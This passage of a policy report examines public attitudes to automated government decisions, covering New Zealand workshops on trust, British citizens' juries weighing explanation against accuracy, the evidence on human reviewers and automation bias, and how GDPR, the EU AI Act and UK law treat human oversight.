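Automation also raised its own concern about how long data last. In the youth support scenario, a participant from the Māori and Pacific youth workshop asked whether things outside their control as a child would follow them around all their life. An algorithm will keep counting an old incident until someone changes the data or the rules, whereas an official might forget it or decide that it no longer matters.

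### How the groups differed

The Digital Council found very low trust in high-stakes government systems, particularly in the workshops with Māori, Pacific, and blind and vision-impaired participants. Without the positions on the board, it is impossible to say how big the gap with the general public was, but some of the strongest criticism of racism in government data came from the general public sessions.

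Participants often differed in how personally they took automated decisions. A member of the general public explained how bias in reoffending data would perpetuate itself. A participant in the Māori and Pacific youth workshop said the parole score confirmed their fears about "the system being built for us to lose", and wanted it removed.

Each group also had its own concerns. Young people who had been in care were used to agencies holding a lot of information about them. One would have felt better if the youth support algorithm drew on more than government records, because they thought agencies saw only whether a person fit a category and missed what that person was working towards. This is unusual, because people worried about privacy generally want governments to use less data. Some migrant and refugee women, by contrast, doubted that anyone could keep their information confidential. One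 of the women thought the government should check the criteria in hiring software, in case it searched for words other than the ones she would use.

The Whānau Ora navigators objected most to what the Council calls deficit data, the records agencies make when something has gone wrong. One navigator had asked a benefits office whether it kept data on the progress of families who had come off benefits, and learned that it didn't. An algorithm trained on such records has information about families only at their worst times, even if every entry is accurate. The navigators wanted agencies to ask families what they hoped for and to collect data on that as well.

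Participants in many of the workshops wanted people like themselves to help create the systems, but differed on how much. Some wanted agencies to consult the people affected about the criteria and to monitor the results. Others wanted more Māori, Pacific and disabled people among the designers and in senior jobs. The most ambitious wanted communities to decide which problems needed solving and to build their own systems.

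In the health scenario, the health board sets up Māori and Pacific clinical leadership and advisory groups. A member of the general public found this reassuring, but a navigator thought it was a token gesture because the board would still be in charge. The navigator said Māori should lead the work themselves, and expected them to design a different algorithm, based partly on *whakapapa* (ancestry and relationships). A health board could hold all the consultations the member of the public wanted without giving Māori any of the power the navigator was asking for. The Council took up the navigator's stronger demand, recommending that the government fund three to five projects designed and led by communities.

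### Is trust the right question?

In October 2020, Māori researchers, technology specialists and community members met to discuss the workshops' findings. They objected to the project's main question, which was what would give people the right level of trust. The Council defined trust as feeling comfortable when you are vulnerable to the consequences of someone else's actions. West and colleagues trace Māori distrust to a long history of officials and researchers collecting data about Māori that did them little good and often portrayed them as a problem. Given that history, the group thought it unreasonable to expect Māori to accept being vulnerable to government algorithms. Asking how to increase their trust assumes that their distrust needs fixing, when it may be a sound judgement of how the government has behaved.

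The experts also found the question of trust one-sided. Pham quotes a view from the meeting: "We will trust the government when they trust us". The experts said that officials had often ignored or played down Māori warnings about proposed programmes. A questionnaire about people's trust in an agency wouldn't measure whether the agency trusts them. Language was another difficulty. About twenty Māori words relate to trust, but none is a full equivalent, and some people at the meeting thought Māori perspectives should be discussed in Māori.

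Another problem is that trust is usually measured one person at a time. West and colleagues give the example of a police programme that tests wastewater for illegal drugs. It can't identify individuals, so it complies with privacy law, but the results can still stigmatise a whole community. When Toi Āria tried out an early version of the Comfort Board, a Māori participant objected to being asked only for his personal view, saying "I don't see myself or my community in this". Facilitators now tell people that they can also answer for their family, their community or the country.

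As an alternative, West and colleagues use a framework called *mana-mahi*, which covers governance (*mana*) and practice (*mahi*). Its six principles are obligations, authority, collective benefit, relationships, reciprocity and guardianship. They raise different questions about a system, such as who controls it, whether Māori as a group benefit, and who will look after it once it is running. The experts worried, for example, that an agency might build an algorithm to find people who need support and later use it to find people to punish. Standing at the top of the Comfort Board to show comfort with the original purpose would give someone no say over the new one. One suggestion was a digital forum of Māori tribes that would oversee how such systems are built and have the first option to build them itself.

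The Council accepted much of this criticism, conceding in its report that trust may not be the best way to frame the issue in some contexts. Pham had already pointed out in *Digital Council for Aotearoa New Zealand #weeknotes (26)* that people can trust something that is ethically unsound. The workshops are still good evidence of what makes people uneasy about particular services. But an agency that aimed to make people more comfortable could try to do so with friendlier letters and a better website, without changing who chooses the criteria.

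## When do they accept a system that cannot explain itself?

Participants in New Zealand wanted to know who had chosen an algorithm's criteria. With some algorithms, even the developers can't say how the inputs led to a particular decision. Explainability is how far someone can explain a system's individual decisions in terms people understand. The best evidence on how much the public values explainability comes from the 2019 citizens' juries in Manchester and Coventry. Most jurors would do without explanations in two medical cases if that meant fewer mistakes, but not in hiring or criminal justice.

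### The choice the jurors faced

The organisers asked juries in Coventry and Manchester, "Should AI systems give an explanation, even if that results in less accurate decisions?" A patient safety research centre at the University of Manchester commissioned the juries with the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, which was preparing guidance on explaining AI decisions. The 18 Coventry jurors met from 18 to 22 February and the 18 Manchester jurors met a week later, according to the Jefferson Center, whose staff ran the sessions.

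At first, jurors worried about jobs, hacking and robots taking over, according to *Citizens Juries on Explainable AI*, a page about the project from the health research centre HeRC. They soon realised that AI was already in use, for example in loan decisions. On the first two days, one witness argued for putting accuracy first and another for putting explanations first. Two more explained the trade-off and the law.

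The jurors spent the next two days on four imaginary scenarios. In the first, the NHS uses AI to diagnose strokes. In the second, a private company uses it to shortlist job applicants. In the third, AI matches donated kidneys with NHS patients. In the fourth, a police force uses AI to choose which offenders can join a rehabilitation programme instead of facing prosecution, much as Durham's police did with HART.

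In each scenario, the organisation could choose one of three systems. The percentages come from the ICO's *Project explAIn Interim report* (2019).

| System | How it works | Accuracy | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | An expert system, which follows rules | 75%, below a human expert | Full: someone can trace the reasoning from start to end |
| B | A random forest, like HART | 85%, level with a human expert | Partial: it is clear which factors matter, but not how |
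| C | Deep learning, which finds complex patterns in large amounts of data | 95%, better than a human expert | None |

With System B, an offender might learn that their postcode mattered but not whether it counted for or against them. In medicine, that might be enough to call the system explainable. The *AI Airlock Explainability Simulation Report* from the MHRA, Britain's medicines regulator, quotes a standard that requires only that the important factors be presented in a way humans can understand.

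The organisers used the same accuracy figures in all four scenarios to keep the choices clear and consistent. The figures were not meant to show how accurate real systems are. HART, for example, was 62 percent accurate, which is lower than even System A.

For each scenario, the jurors watched a video interview with someone who knew the field. Allan Tucker, a computer scientist at Brunel University London, described the explanations the systems might give. The jurors then listed advantages and disadvantages in small groups before voting.

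### How they voted

| Number of jurors, out of 36 | Stroke | Kidney | Hiring | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose System A (full explanation) | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| Chose System B (partial explanation) | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| Chose System C (no explanation) | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |
| Thought it very or fairly important for the person to get an explanation | 10 | 13 | 24 | 26 |
| Said it mattered very much or quite a lot if System C gave almost none | 9 | 4 | 22 | 26 |

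In the two medical scenarios, almost everyone chose the most accurate system. In hiring and criminal justice, about three-quarters of jurors gave up at least ten percentage points of accuracy to get some explanation. System A received the most votes in criminal justice but not a majority.

Many people who value explanations won't accept more mistakes to get them. Thirteen jurors thought a kidney patient should get an explanation, but only three chose a system that gave one, so at least ten of the 13 voted for System C, which gave none. Asking only whether explanations are important would not have revealed this. Van der Veer and colleagues mention a survey in which 88 percent of 170 physicians preferred explainable AI, but the physicians weren't asked how much accuracy they would give up for it. Doctors may also have more use for an explanation than patients do, because they often have to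 answer for the decision.

The two juries voted in similar ways except on hiring. In Manchester, each system got six votes, while 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose System B. The overall majority for a partial explanation in hiring therefore came entirely from Coventry. Both juries had the same facilitators, witnesses and materials, so the difference most likely came from who was on each jury and how their discussions happened to go. The hiring result is the least secure of the four and the only one about a private organisation.

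On the last day, the jurors answered general questions. None thought AI should explain its decisions in every context, and only one wanted explanations where a human wouldn't normally give any. Where people usually explain their decisions, most jurors wanted AI to give a similar explanation. They also ranked ways to build public confidence in AI decisions, and six of their top ten involved education or public awareness.

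### What the jurors wanted explanations for

Jurors mostly wanted explanations that people could use. A rejected job applicant could check that the employer had a proper reason, or improve before applying again. An offender could find out what to work on during rehabilitation. Jurors also thought explanations would help people find bias and challenge unfair decisions. Some hoped explanations would help victims understand why the police had offered someone a place on the programme.

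A stroke patient can do much less with an explanation than an applicant can. The patient needs the right treatment quickly, and jurors said that explanations could come later. They had heard that most stroke patients don't ask how doctors reached the diagnosis. Some also pointed out that patients can't change the medical facts behind a diagnosis, whereas an applicant can gain a qualification.

The scenarios also differed in how much jurors valued accuracy. In hiring, they weren't convinced that there was always one best person for the job, and they thought better matching would help recruitment companies more than applicants. In criminal justice, one juror said accuracy mattered less because the data were "so subjective anyway", and another doubted that AI could judge whether someone would reoffend. Jurors who chose explanations in these cases may have doubted that the accuracy they gave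 up was achievable or useful. Accuracy is also harder to check for reoffending than for stroke, because doctors can usually confirm a stroke but the police know about reoffending only when they catch someone.

Some of the eight jurors who chose System C in criminal justice wanted to protect the public by identifying the people most likely to reoffend. Another thought it would remove the bias of individual officers. One argued that accuracy mattered most because the decision could determine someone's future. Other jurors wanted an explanation for much the same reason, because a wrong decision could affect a person for years. High stakes alone therefore don't determine which system people prefer.

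In the stroke scenario, the five jurors who chose System B thought some explanation could improve aftercare or help prevent another stroke. Even some jurors who favored accuracy asked who would be responsible if a wrong diagnosis killed someone.

Some jurors also had practical reasons for doing without explanations. Several said that leaving them out would save money and staff time. Others thought that people might not understand the reasoning, or might be too ill or upset to take it in. The ICO points out that these people might still want other information, such as how the system was tested.

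The accuracy figures used in the votes measured how often each system is right the first time. If people can use an explanation to get mistakes corrected, it may be more useful to compare how often the final decision is right. In 100 cases, System A makes 25 mistakes, System B makes 15 and System C makes five. Suppose nobody can find System C's mistakes because it gives no reasons, and no one overturns a correct decision. System A would then match System C if people corrected 20 of its 25 mistakes, and System B would if they corrected ten of its 15.

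Few stroke patients would have time to get a mistake corrected. Job applicants and offenders have longer, but an appeals process would have to be exceptionally good to catch 80 percent of mistakes. So the jurors who chose System A in criminal justice were probably not just trying to minimise mistakes. They seem to have thought that the police owe people reasons, even when a system that gives none would be right more often.

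### The patient who doesn't get the kidney

The kidney vote is harder to explain this way. According to HeRC, the jurors thought speed was less essential here than in stroke diagnosis, so there would be more time for explanations. Yet System C did even better here. One group in Coventry compared a patient who gets a kidney to a lottery winner, who needs to know that they have won but not "which order the balls come up".

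However, every kidney that goes to one patient leaves others waiting. A patient who keeps missing out could use an explanation in the same ways that jurors valued in hiring, such as to correct an error in their records, try to lose weight if that would help, or argue that the criteria were unfair. A few jurors did consider this. Some complained that they couldn't tell how System C used body mass index, blood pressure and lifestyle. Another thought the data would favour people who were already healthier, because hospitals know little about how sicker patients would do with a transplant.

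Industry representatives who later discussed the results with the ICO suspected that the jurors had thought mainly about patients for whom the system was right. They questioned whether people would give up explanations so readily if they imagined getting the wrong diagnosis or match. The ICO accepted that the wording of the questions may have encouraged jurors to think this way. The choice of witnesses could also have mattered. The jurors heard from a support worker at the Stroke Association and a patient waiting for a kidney, but in the other scenarios they heard from recruitment agency staff and criminal justice experts, and not from a rejected applicant or anyone the police had arrested.

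A patient who misses out on a kidney still has a good reason to support System C. Jurors thought better matches would mean fewer rejected kidneys. When a transplant fails, the patient may go back on the waiting list, and someone else has lost the chance to receive that kidney. Fewer failures would shorten the wait for everyone. A person who didn't know their place on the list could reasonably choose the more accurate system.

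But this argument applies only to predicting whether a transplant will work. One juror called System C the fairest because it was based on "organ suitability alone". If a kidney would suit several patients, someone must set a policy for choosing between them, as in the New Zealand example of the 80-year-old and the 10-year-old. A hospital could explain that policy to a patient even if it couldn't explain the prediction. The vote is good evidence that jurors would accept an opaque prediction of organ suitability, but it doesn't show that they would accept an unexplained rule for choosing between suitable patients.

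### Was the trade-off real?

Some of the industry representatives also called the choice between accuracy and explanation a false one. Developers can find ways to explain some very accurate systems, and a simple model is sometimes as accurate as a complex one. If the representatives are right, the jurors gave up explanations in the medical scenarios only because the organisers told them they had to.

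The organisers knew about this objection when they designed the juries. The ICO replies that it gave jurors a clear choice to learn how much they valued explanations and why. It also wanted their views on accurate but opaque systems, which it thought were rare in 2019 but might become common. This is a fair defence of the method, since almost everyone would presumably accept an explanation that involved no trade-off. But the ICO admits that the design may have led jurors to put too much faith in accuracy, partly because the design left out how robust the systems were.

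Whether there is a real trade-off depends largely on the data. In *Build your system to ensure you are able to extract relevant information*, part of its later guidance, the ICO says that opaque models, whose workings people can't understand, are likely to work best for classifying images and recognising speech. It tells organisations to avoid them for data about people's behaviour or social characteristics because of the risk of discrimination. It also says that more interpretable models can perform very well, especially when the data is carefully prepared. Van der Veer and colleagues likewise accept that simple models sometimes match complex ones in healthcare.

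Most of the government systems discussed so far use records such as past convictions, visa applications and benefit claims, which are closer to the second kind of data than to images. An agency can test an opaque model and an interpretable one on its own records to see whether the opaque one is more accurate. The ICO found that some banks and insurers already run opaque "challenger" models for comparison, while using interpretable ones for decisions about customers. Van der Veer and colleagues suggest that hospitals could show staff the results of a simple model and a complex one side by side.

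The objection affects the four votes differently. Doctors use brain scans to diagnose strokes, so the trade-off is plausible there and the jurors' choice remains relevant. Kidney matching can draw on measurements such as blood and tissue type, and a simple model might do nearly as well, so the jurors may have given up explanations for little gain in accuracy. In criminal justice, the objection strengthens the result. Fifteen jurors chose a full explanation even though they believed it would reduce accuracy by 20 percentage points. If the real loss is smaller, more people would probably choose it.

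*Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts* (Hunsicker, König and Langer, 2025) tested whether people make similar choices without five days of deliberation. Online, 468 participants chose between systems with the same accuracy levels as those offered to the juries and full, partial or no transparency. Each participant took the role of someone selecting a system for an organisation in one setting (medicine, hiring, credit scoring or criminal justice). The whole study took about seven minutes.

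People given the medical case again favoured accuracy more than people given the other cases, but the difference was much smaller than among the jurors. The paper's regression implies that a little over 40 percent of them chose the most accurate system, compared with about 30 percent in the other settings. In the juries, the share was close to 90 percent for the medical scenarios and just under 25 percent for the others. The two studies therefore roughly agree except on medicine.

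One possible reason is that the experiment's medical case was about predicting an eye disease, which is less urgent than diagnosing a stroke. The jurors had also spent days hearing evidence and deliberating, and may have persuaded one another that accuracy mattered most. Either way, nine in ten is too high to apply to medical AI in general.

The experiment is also relevant to the ICO's worry about wording. Hunsicker and colleagues told some people that a system was right in 95 percent of cases and others that it was wrong in 5 percent. The wording had no clear effect on which system people chose, but those who saw the positive version trusted their chosen system more. However, mentioning errors is very different from asking people to imagine that they are the patient with the wrong diagnosis.

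The setting and the other conditions the researchers varied explained only about 4 percent of the variation in people's choices. People who tend to trust automated systems leaned towards accuracy, and those who like to explore how technology works leaned towards transparency. A rule that suits most people in a given service will therefore leave many dissatisfied. The experiment can't show whether the trade-off between accuracy and transparency is real, because it too offered no system that was both highly accurate and fully transparent.

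### Are the explanations true?

The jurors' reasoning works only if an explanation gives the real reasons for a decision. System A's would, since anyone could trace its steps, but many explanations of opaque systems come from a second tool that only approximates the system. The ICO warns that these tools don't give a full picture. A language model can write a fluent reason for its own answer, but that reason is just more generated text and may leave out whatever led to the answer. A benefits office could then send out letters that look like System A's explanations while using a system as opaque as System C, and a claimant might spend an appeal disputing something that made no difference. One partial check is to change the fact given as the reason and run the case again. If the decision stays the same, that fact was probably not decisive. People aren't always reliable either, and some industry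 representatives told the ICO that human explanations often serve the person giving them. They thought AI should meet a higher standard, whereas most jurors wanted AI explanations to be like human ones.

### How the regulator used the votes

An ICO official promised in *When it comes to explaining AI decisions, context matters* (Hubbard, 2019) that the findings would feed directly into the ICO's guidance. The ICO and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, published that guidance in May 2020. According to the ICO's *Part 1 The basics of explaining AI*, it is advice on good practice, not a statutory code.

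The juries' influence is easiest to see in the ICO's *What are the contextual factors?*, which draws mainly on the research with the public. It tells organisations to consider the field they work in, the effect of the decision, the type of data, the urgency and the audience. Several of these factors resemble the reasons jurors gave. For example, it says that people are more likely to want to act on an explanation if they can change the behaviour behind a decision. It also says that if the decision is urgent, they are more likely to want to know what happens next and whether the system is safe.

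But the ICO did not treat the medical votes as permission to give no explanation. It separated the reasons for a decision from other things people might want to know, such as who is responsible and how well the system performs. In *Select priority explanations by considering the domain, use case and impact*, it says organisations should prioritise reasons and responsibility in most cases. In medicine, it suggests that a doctor could examine complicated reasoning on the patient's behalf.

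The guidance also says that organisations should use a black box only if extra tools can explain its results well enough for the setting. System C gave no explanation, so a hospital following this advice could not use it in the form the jurors saw. Even System B would need extra tools, because it was a random forest, which the ICO counts as a black box. Van der Veer and colleagues drew a more permissive conclusion from the same votes. They argued against a general right to an explanation, particularly where providing a good one would make an advanced system less accurate.

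The ICO consulted on draft guidance about automated decisions in spring 2026, after the law changed. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports that the ICO tells organisations in the draft to avoid overly technical explanations of algorithms and code. Some jurors raised the same problem in 2019, when they doubted that people would understand the reasoning behind a diagnosis or a police decision.

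## What do they mean by human review, and can it do what they want from it?

Human review means that a person who can change a decision examines the system's output before or after the decision takes effect. Groups in Britain, Belgium and New Zealand all wanted people involved in automated decisions, but not always in the same role. A person can decide with a system's advice, check its decisions before they take effect, hear challenges afterwards, or answer for the results. Experiments suggest that people often fail to catch a system's mistakes and sometimes add their own, although one large trial found that experienced staff made good use of an algorithm. Those experiments did not test the separate skill of listening to someone's circumstances and making an exception.

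### Four jobs for a person

The RSA's jurors asked for people in all four jobs. They wanted doctors and custody officers to make the decision themselves, treating the system's prediction as one fact among several. They also wanted each prediction to come with a stated level of accuracy, so that the official would know how much weight to give it. They wanted officials to have this discretion because they thought a system would miss circumstances that were not in its data. New Zealand participants likewise wanted empathy and cultural understanding in complex decisions.

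Checking a decision before it takes effect is a narrower job, meant to catch errors. One juror remembered that when calculators were new, people added the figures up again to make sure. Another asked whether a desk sergeant who did the assessment himself would reach the same answer as the machine. Both were describing someone who works the case out independently, which is much more than reading the system's answer and finding it plausible.

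Jurors also wanted to be able to appeal to a person, so that people who had lost out could explain their side. An appeal can correct errors too, but only for people who know about the decision and have the energy to fight it. In New Zealand's immigration scenario, one participant was glad that somebody would review the case, but said appeals are stressful and asked who would be in charge of this one.

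Deliberators also want a human reviewer to take responsibility for the decision. The RSA's jurors asked whether a human would always be responsible for what a computer had decided or helped to decide, and some feared that officials would use the system to evade blame. The jurors couldn't settle who should answer for a mistake in the NHS. The Cambridgeshire participants wanted a named person for every system, but that person might never look at an individual case, so naming someone does not guarantee human review.

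Empathy can be part of more than one of these jobs. A kind nurse who delivers a decision she had no part in and can't change would satisfy a juror who wanted bad news given face to face, but not one who wanted a person with discretion over the decision. Jurors also disagreed about how long people would want this contact. A psychiatric nurse on the jury said that people value speaking directly to a doctor, while another juror thought this was a cultural expectation that future generations might not share.

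Few people wanted an official involved in every decision. The RSA's jury asked for oversight in proportion to a decision's significance, and New Zealand participants were happy to leave simple checks to a machine. Some trusted a machine more than a person, like one youth leader who preferred an algorithm to a tired doctor.

### Workshops in four countries

*A cold, technical decision-maker* (Woodruff, Anderson and colleagues, 2020), by researchers at Google and the research company Ipsos, is the most detailed study of why people want a human involved. It reports on five three-hour workshops held in November and December 2019, two in Germany and one each in Finland, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each had 12 participants, who spent about an hour on how AI works, then split into groups of six to discuss two scenarios from a set covering stroke diagnosis, job applications, credit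 scores and law enforcement.

Woodruff and colleagues based their workshop format partly on the juries in Manchester and Coventry. In each scenario, people chose between three systems that traded accuracy against explanations, appeals or oversight. But the workshops had no expert witnesses, and the voting procedure varied between them, so the paper doesn't report the votes. The study is useful for learning what reasons people had, but it can't show how common each reason was.

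Participants wanted explanations for much the same reasons as the jurors. Some also worried that doctors would stop learning about strokes if a machine diagnosed them without giving reasons. But explanations were not always people's top priority. One American did not expect to understand the explanation and would choose the most accurate system, as long as there was someone to discuss the result with.

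The study's main new idea is negotiability, the ability to ask for an exception. The person asking accepts that the data are correct and that the system has followed its rules, but wants the decision-maker to consider something the rules leave out. One American gave the example of a family facing huge medical bills after a child falls out of a tree. A British participant who worked in social housing thought a chatbot could tell tenants how to pay their rent, but a tenant who couldn't pay would always need a human.

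Improving a system's accuracy would not help that tenant, because the system has made no mistake. Participants also saw some benefit in human inconsistency. One had phoned a credit card company twice in a day and got two different answers. A German participant feared that if every employer used the same software, someone it rejected could send a thousand applications and fail each time.

Woodruff and colleagues acknowledge that inconsistency is a drawback, since organisations automate partly to remove it and the bias that can come with it. People who are confident and speak the official's language well will probably negotiate better than others. In a public service, an exception may also disadvantage someone else, as when moving one patient up a waiting list makes others wait longer. A public body could limit the unfairness by publishing the grounds for exceptions and recording who gets them,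 though this would give officials less freedom to handle unforeseen cases.

Participants described AI as cold and rigid, and some felt that a decision with no human involvement devalued the person it was about. They cared much less about having a human involved when the facts were clear. One American thought a camera that records a car running a red light could issue the ticket without explanation, and a German participant would not need a human judge for a parking fine if the photograph was accurate.

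A few people preferred a less accurate system because they thought its decisions would be easier to overturn. One American chose, for law enforcement, the system that was right 75 percent of the time, reasoning that nobody would trust it enough to use it as evidence. This reasoning assumes that officials will be reluctant to contradict a system with a good record.

### Do reviewers catch mistakes?

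Some of the RSA's jurors doubted that officials would resist a system's advice. One said, "It's not informing; it's making decisions for you. People are lazy." Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. People can also make the opposite mistake and reject advice that is right, which is called algorithm aversion.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) found both in an experiment with 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to pay back, and the professionals earned more if they chose well. A third of the professionals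 had no AI, a third had advice from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from a system that favoured men and Germans.

The professionals were just as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, even though the researchers had told them which was which. Without AI, they had tended to favour women, but the discriminatory system led them to favour men. The fair system removed their gender bias but not their bias over nationality.

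Participants didn't follow either system closely. Even when the system gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. They were poor reviewers because they let discrimination through and rejected useful predictions. The EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the European Commission, concluded from the experiment that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a similar result from an American hiring experiment. Participants picked three of five candidates to interview, and their choices mirrored the racial bias in the suggestions they saw.

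Training may make people less likely to follow wrong AI advice, but not less likely to reject correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports an experiment in which members of the general public followed wrong AI advice in 9 percent of 1,592 trials, compared with 3.9 percent for cadets at West Point, the US military academy. The 9 percent is a share of all trials, including those where the advice was right, so people who were given wrong advice must have followed it more often than that. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice.

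When a government decides whether to add a reviewer, it matters both how often the reviewer would miss a wrong decision and how often they would overturn a correct one. Suppose a system decides 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer who corrects 40 of those mistakes but overturns 50 of the 900 correct decisions leaves 110 mistakes, ten more than without a review.

Officials doing their own jobs may do better than these results suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and were often trying to finish quickly. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks that matched their work. Gaudeul and colleagues tested professionals, but asked them to predict how many sums a stranger could do, which is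 unlike ordinary recruitment.

The strongest evidence in favour of human judgement comes from real decisions in an American child protection agency, where Grimon and Mills (2025, *Better Together?*) ran a randomised trial with a sample of 4,681. Teams of about five social workers decided which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For some families, chosen at random, they could also choose to consult a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child would later go into foster care.

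When teams had access to the score, 21 percent fewer children later went to hospital with injuries, although the teams did not investigate more families overall. They also investigated fewer Black children with low risk scores. The teams didn't simply pick the families with the highest scores. Their notes suggest that the score left them freer to discuss what had changed in a family, which the algorithm couldn't account for.

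Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams also did better than the algorithm would have done alone. This is less certain than the comparison with unaided staff, because the agency could not legally or practically let the algorithm decide alone. The setting also favoured the teams, because the social workers had information that the algorithm lacked, discussed each case as a group and were free to ignore the score. The trial supports the RSA jurors' idea of a professional who decides with advice, but it provides little evidence about a lone official who approves a queue of finished decisions.

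### Can a reviewer make a bad system look safe?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks that requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examines 41 policies and finds two flaws. The policies rely on oversight that, on the evidence, people can't reliably provide. And because the oversight looks like a safeguard, it legitimises flawed algorithms that a government might otherwise have to fix or abandon. If something goes wrong, the agency and its supplier can blame the person who approved the decision.

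Witnesses assured the RSA's jury that a custody officer had the final say over HART, the Durham police tool, which eased some of the jurors' concerns. But the jurors heard no figures on how often officers disagreed with HART or whether they were right to. Their support for a tool that only informs decisions therefore depended partly on a safeguard they could not judge.

Green would make institutions responsible instead of relying on individual reviewers. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review the case before the agency could adopt the system. This fits with many deliberators' requests for independent audits and a say in whether a system was needed. But Green's proposal wouldn't replace the official who listens to a tenant's reasons for not paying the rent. Green's evidence is mainly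 about whether people can correct algorithms, and someone who is bad at spotting statistical errors can still be good at recognising hardship.

### What a reviewer needs

Those who still want human oversight reply that agencies should give reviewers enough time, the right information, real authority and a reason to disagree.

Time for review is the easiest requirement to neglect, because agencies often automate to save time. Hindi's *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?* (2025) quotes Green's observation that reviewers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases. Supervisors can measure how long reviewers spend on each case. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests random audits of how officials respond to a system's recommendations, which could identify officials who approve cases too quickly to have read them.

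A reviewer also needs information that the system didn't have, or at least a reason to doubt its answer. A reason for doubt can be hard to find when the software appears only to apply the law. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines Avola, which an official register of algorithms describes as a support tool for caseworkers, who make the final decision. Caseworkers may assume that Avola can't be biased because it follows legal rules, and so miss errors people made when writing those rules or entering the data.

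Warning reviewers about bias might help. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, asked 48 non-experts to make parole decisions alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of the AI's possible ethnic bias. Their decisions were significantly fairer with the chart than when they decided alone. However, the recommendations were already balanced, and adding the chart made decisions only marginally fairer than recommendations alone. The researchers also generated the bias figures at random, so the study can't show whether people would correct the bias of a real system.

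*Beyond accuracy* (2026) points out that when a system sends only some outputs to a person, for instance those with a low confidence score, reviewers can't correct errors in the rest. If a wrong output about a claimant gets a high confidence score, even an excellent reviewer won't catch it, because they won't see the file. Checking a random sample of the high-confidence cases would show how often this happens.

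Reviewers need support to use their authority to override a system. The RSA's jurors wanted staff to have enough training and support to challenge a result that contradicted their professional judgement. Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed professionals who asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI, and who said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. The person accountable for a system also needs authority. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that a manager who neither understands a system nor can change it is not truly responsible for it, even if the organisation chart gives them that role.

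Human reviewers often have an incentive to agree with the system. In an experiment with 2,784 people, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, participants corrected fewer of an AI's mistakes when a correction took extra effort. An official who can agree with one click but must write a paragraph to disagree has the same reason to let mistakes stand. An agency could ask for a short reason either way, or have officials record their own view before they see the system's. Before relying on its reviewers, it could also test whether they catch mistakes by mixing cases with known answers in among real ones.

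Thorough review of every case could use up the savings from automation. One compromise is to review only the decisions that hurt people. *AllotNet* (2026), which describes a model for allocating humanitarian aid, follows the rule that a system may build a queue for human review but may not reject anyone on its own. A benefits office could adopt the same rule and approve clear claims automatically. The rule suits parole less well, because releasing someone by mistake can also do serious harm.

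### What the law requires

European and British law each provide some of what deliberators asked for. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Under the first two exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Many government decisions fall under the third, where the authorising law must contain suitable safeguards but Article 22 doesn't list them.

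Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which leaves out most tools that help officials decide. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in 2023 by ruling that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A welfare office that nearly always follows a risk score might therefore come under Article 22, even though an official signs the decision letter.

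The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, covers decision support directly. It classes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits as high-risk, along with many used in policing, migration and recruitment. Article 14 requires that people can oversee these systems effectively. *Better together: human oversight as means to achieve fairness in the European AI Act governance* explains that the main aim is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and that overseers must be able to understand and respond to anomalies and override the system. The Act also specifically mentions automation bias. Article 26 says that the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These requirements resemble the list of what a reviewer needs, but the Act doesn't set a minimum time per case or require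 proof that overseers catch errors.

The original text applies these duties from 2 August 2026 and gives public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the start for systems of this kind until 2 December 2027 at the latest.

In the United Kingdom, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 with more permissive rules, which took effect in February 2026. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement". If such a decision is significant, the organisation must tell the person about it and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest it. Approval by an official who reads none of the cases should not count as meaningful involvement, so whether someone has these rights could depend on evidence of how reviewers behave. The police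 have separate, similar rules.

| What the person does | GDPR Article 22 | EU AI Act | UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides with the system's advice | Not required, and the article usually stops applying if someone does | Partly: the official must be able to ignore or override a high-risk system | Not required, and the safeguards stop applying if the involvement is meaningful |
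| Checks before the decision takes effect | Not required | Partly: someone must be able to step in, but need not check every case | Not required |
| Hears a challenge afterwards | Yes for contracts and consent; otherwise it depends on the authorising law | Not part of the oversight duty | Yes, for significant decisions without meaningful human involvement |
| Answers for the result | The organisation is responsible, with no named official | Partly: the organisation must assign overseers, but need not name them to the public | The organisation is responsible, with no named official |

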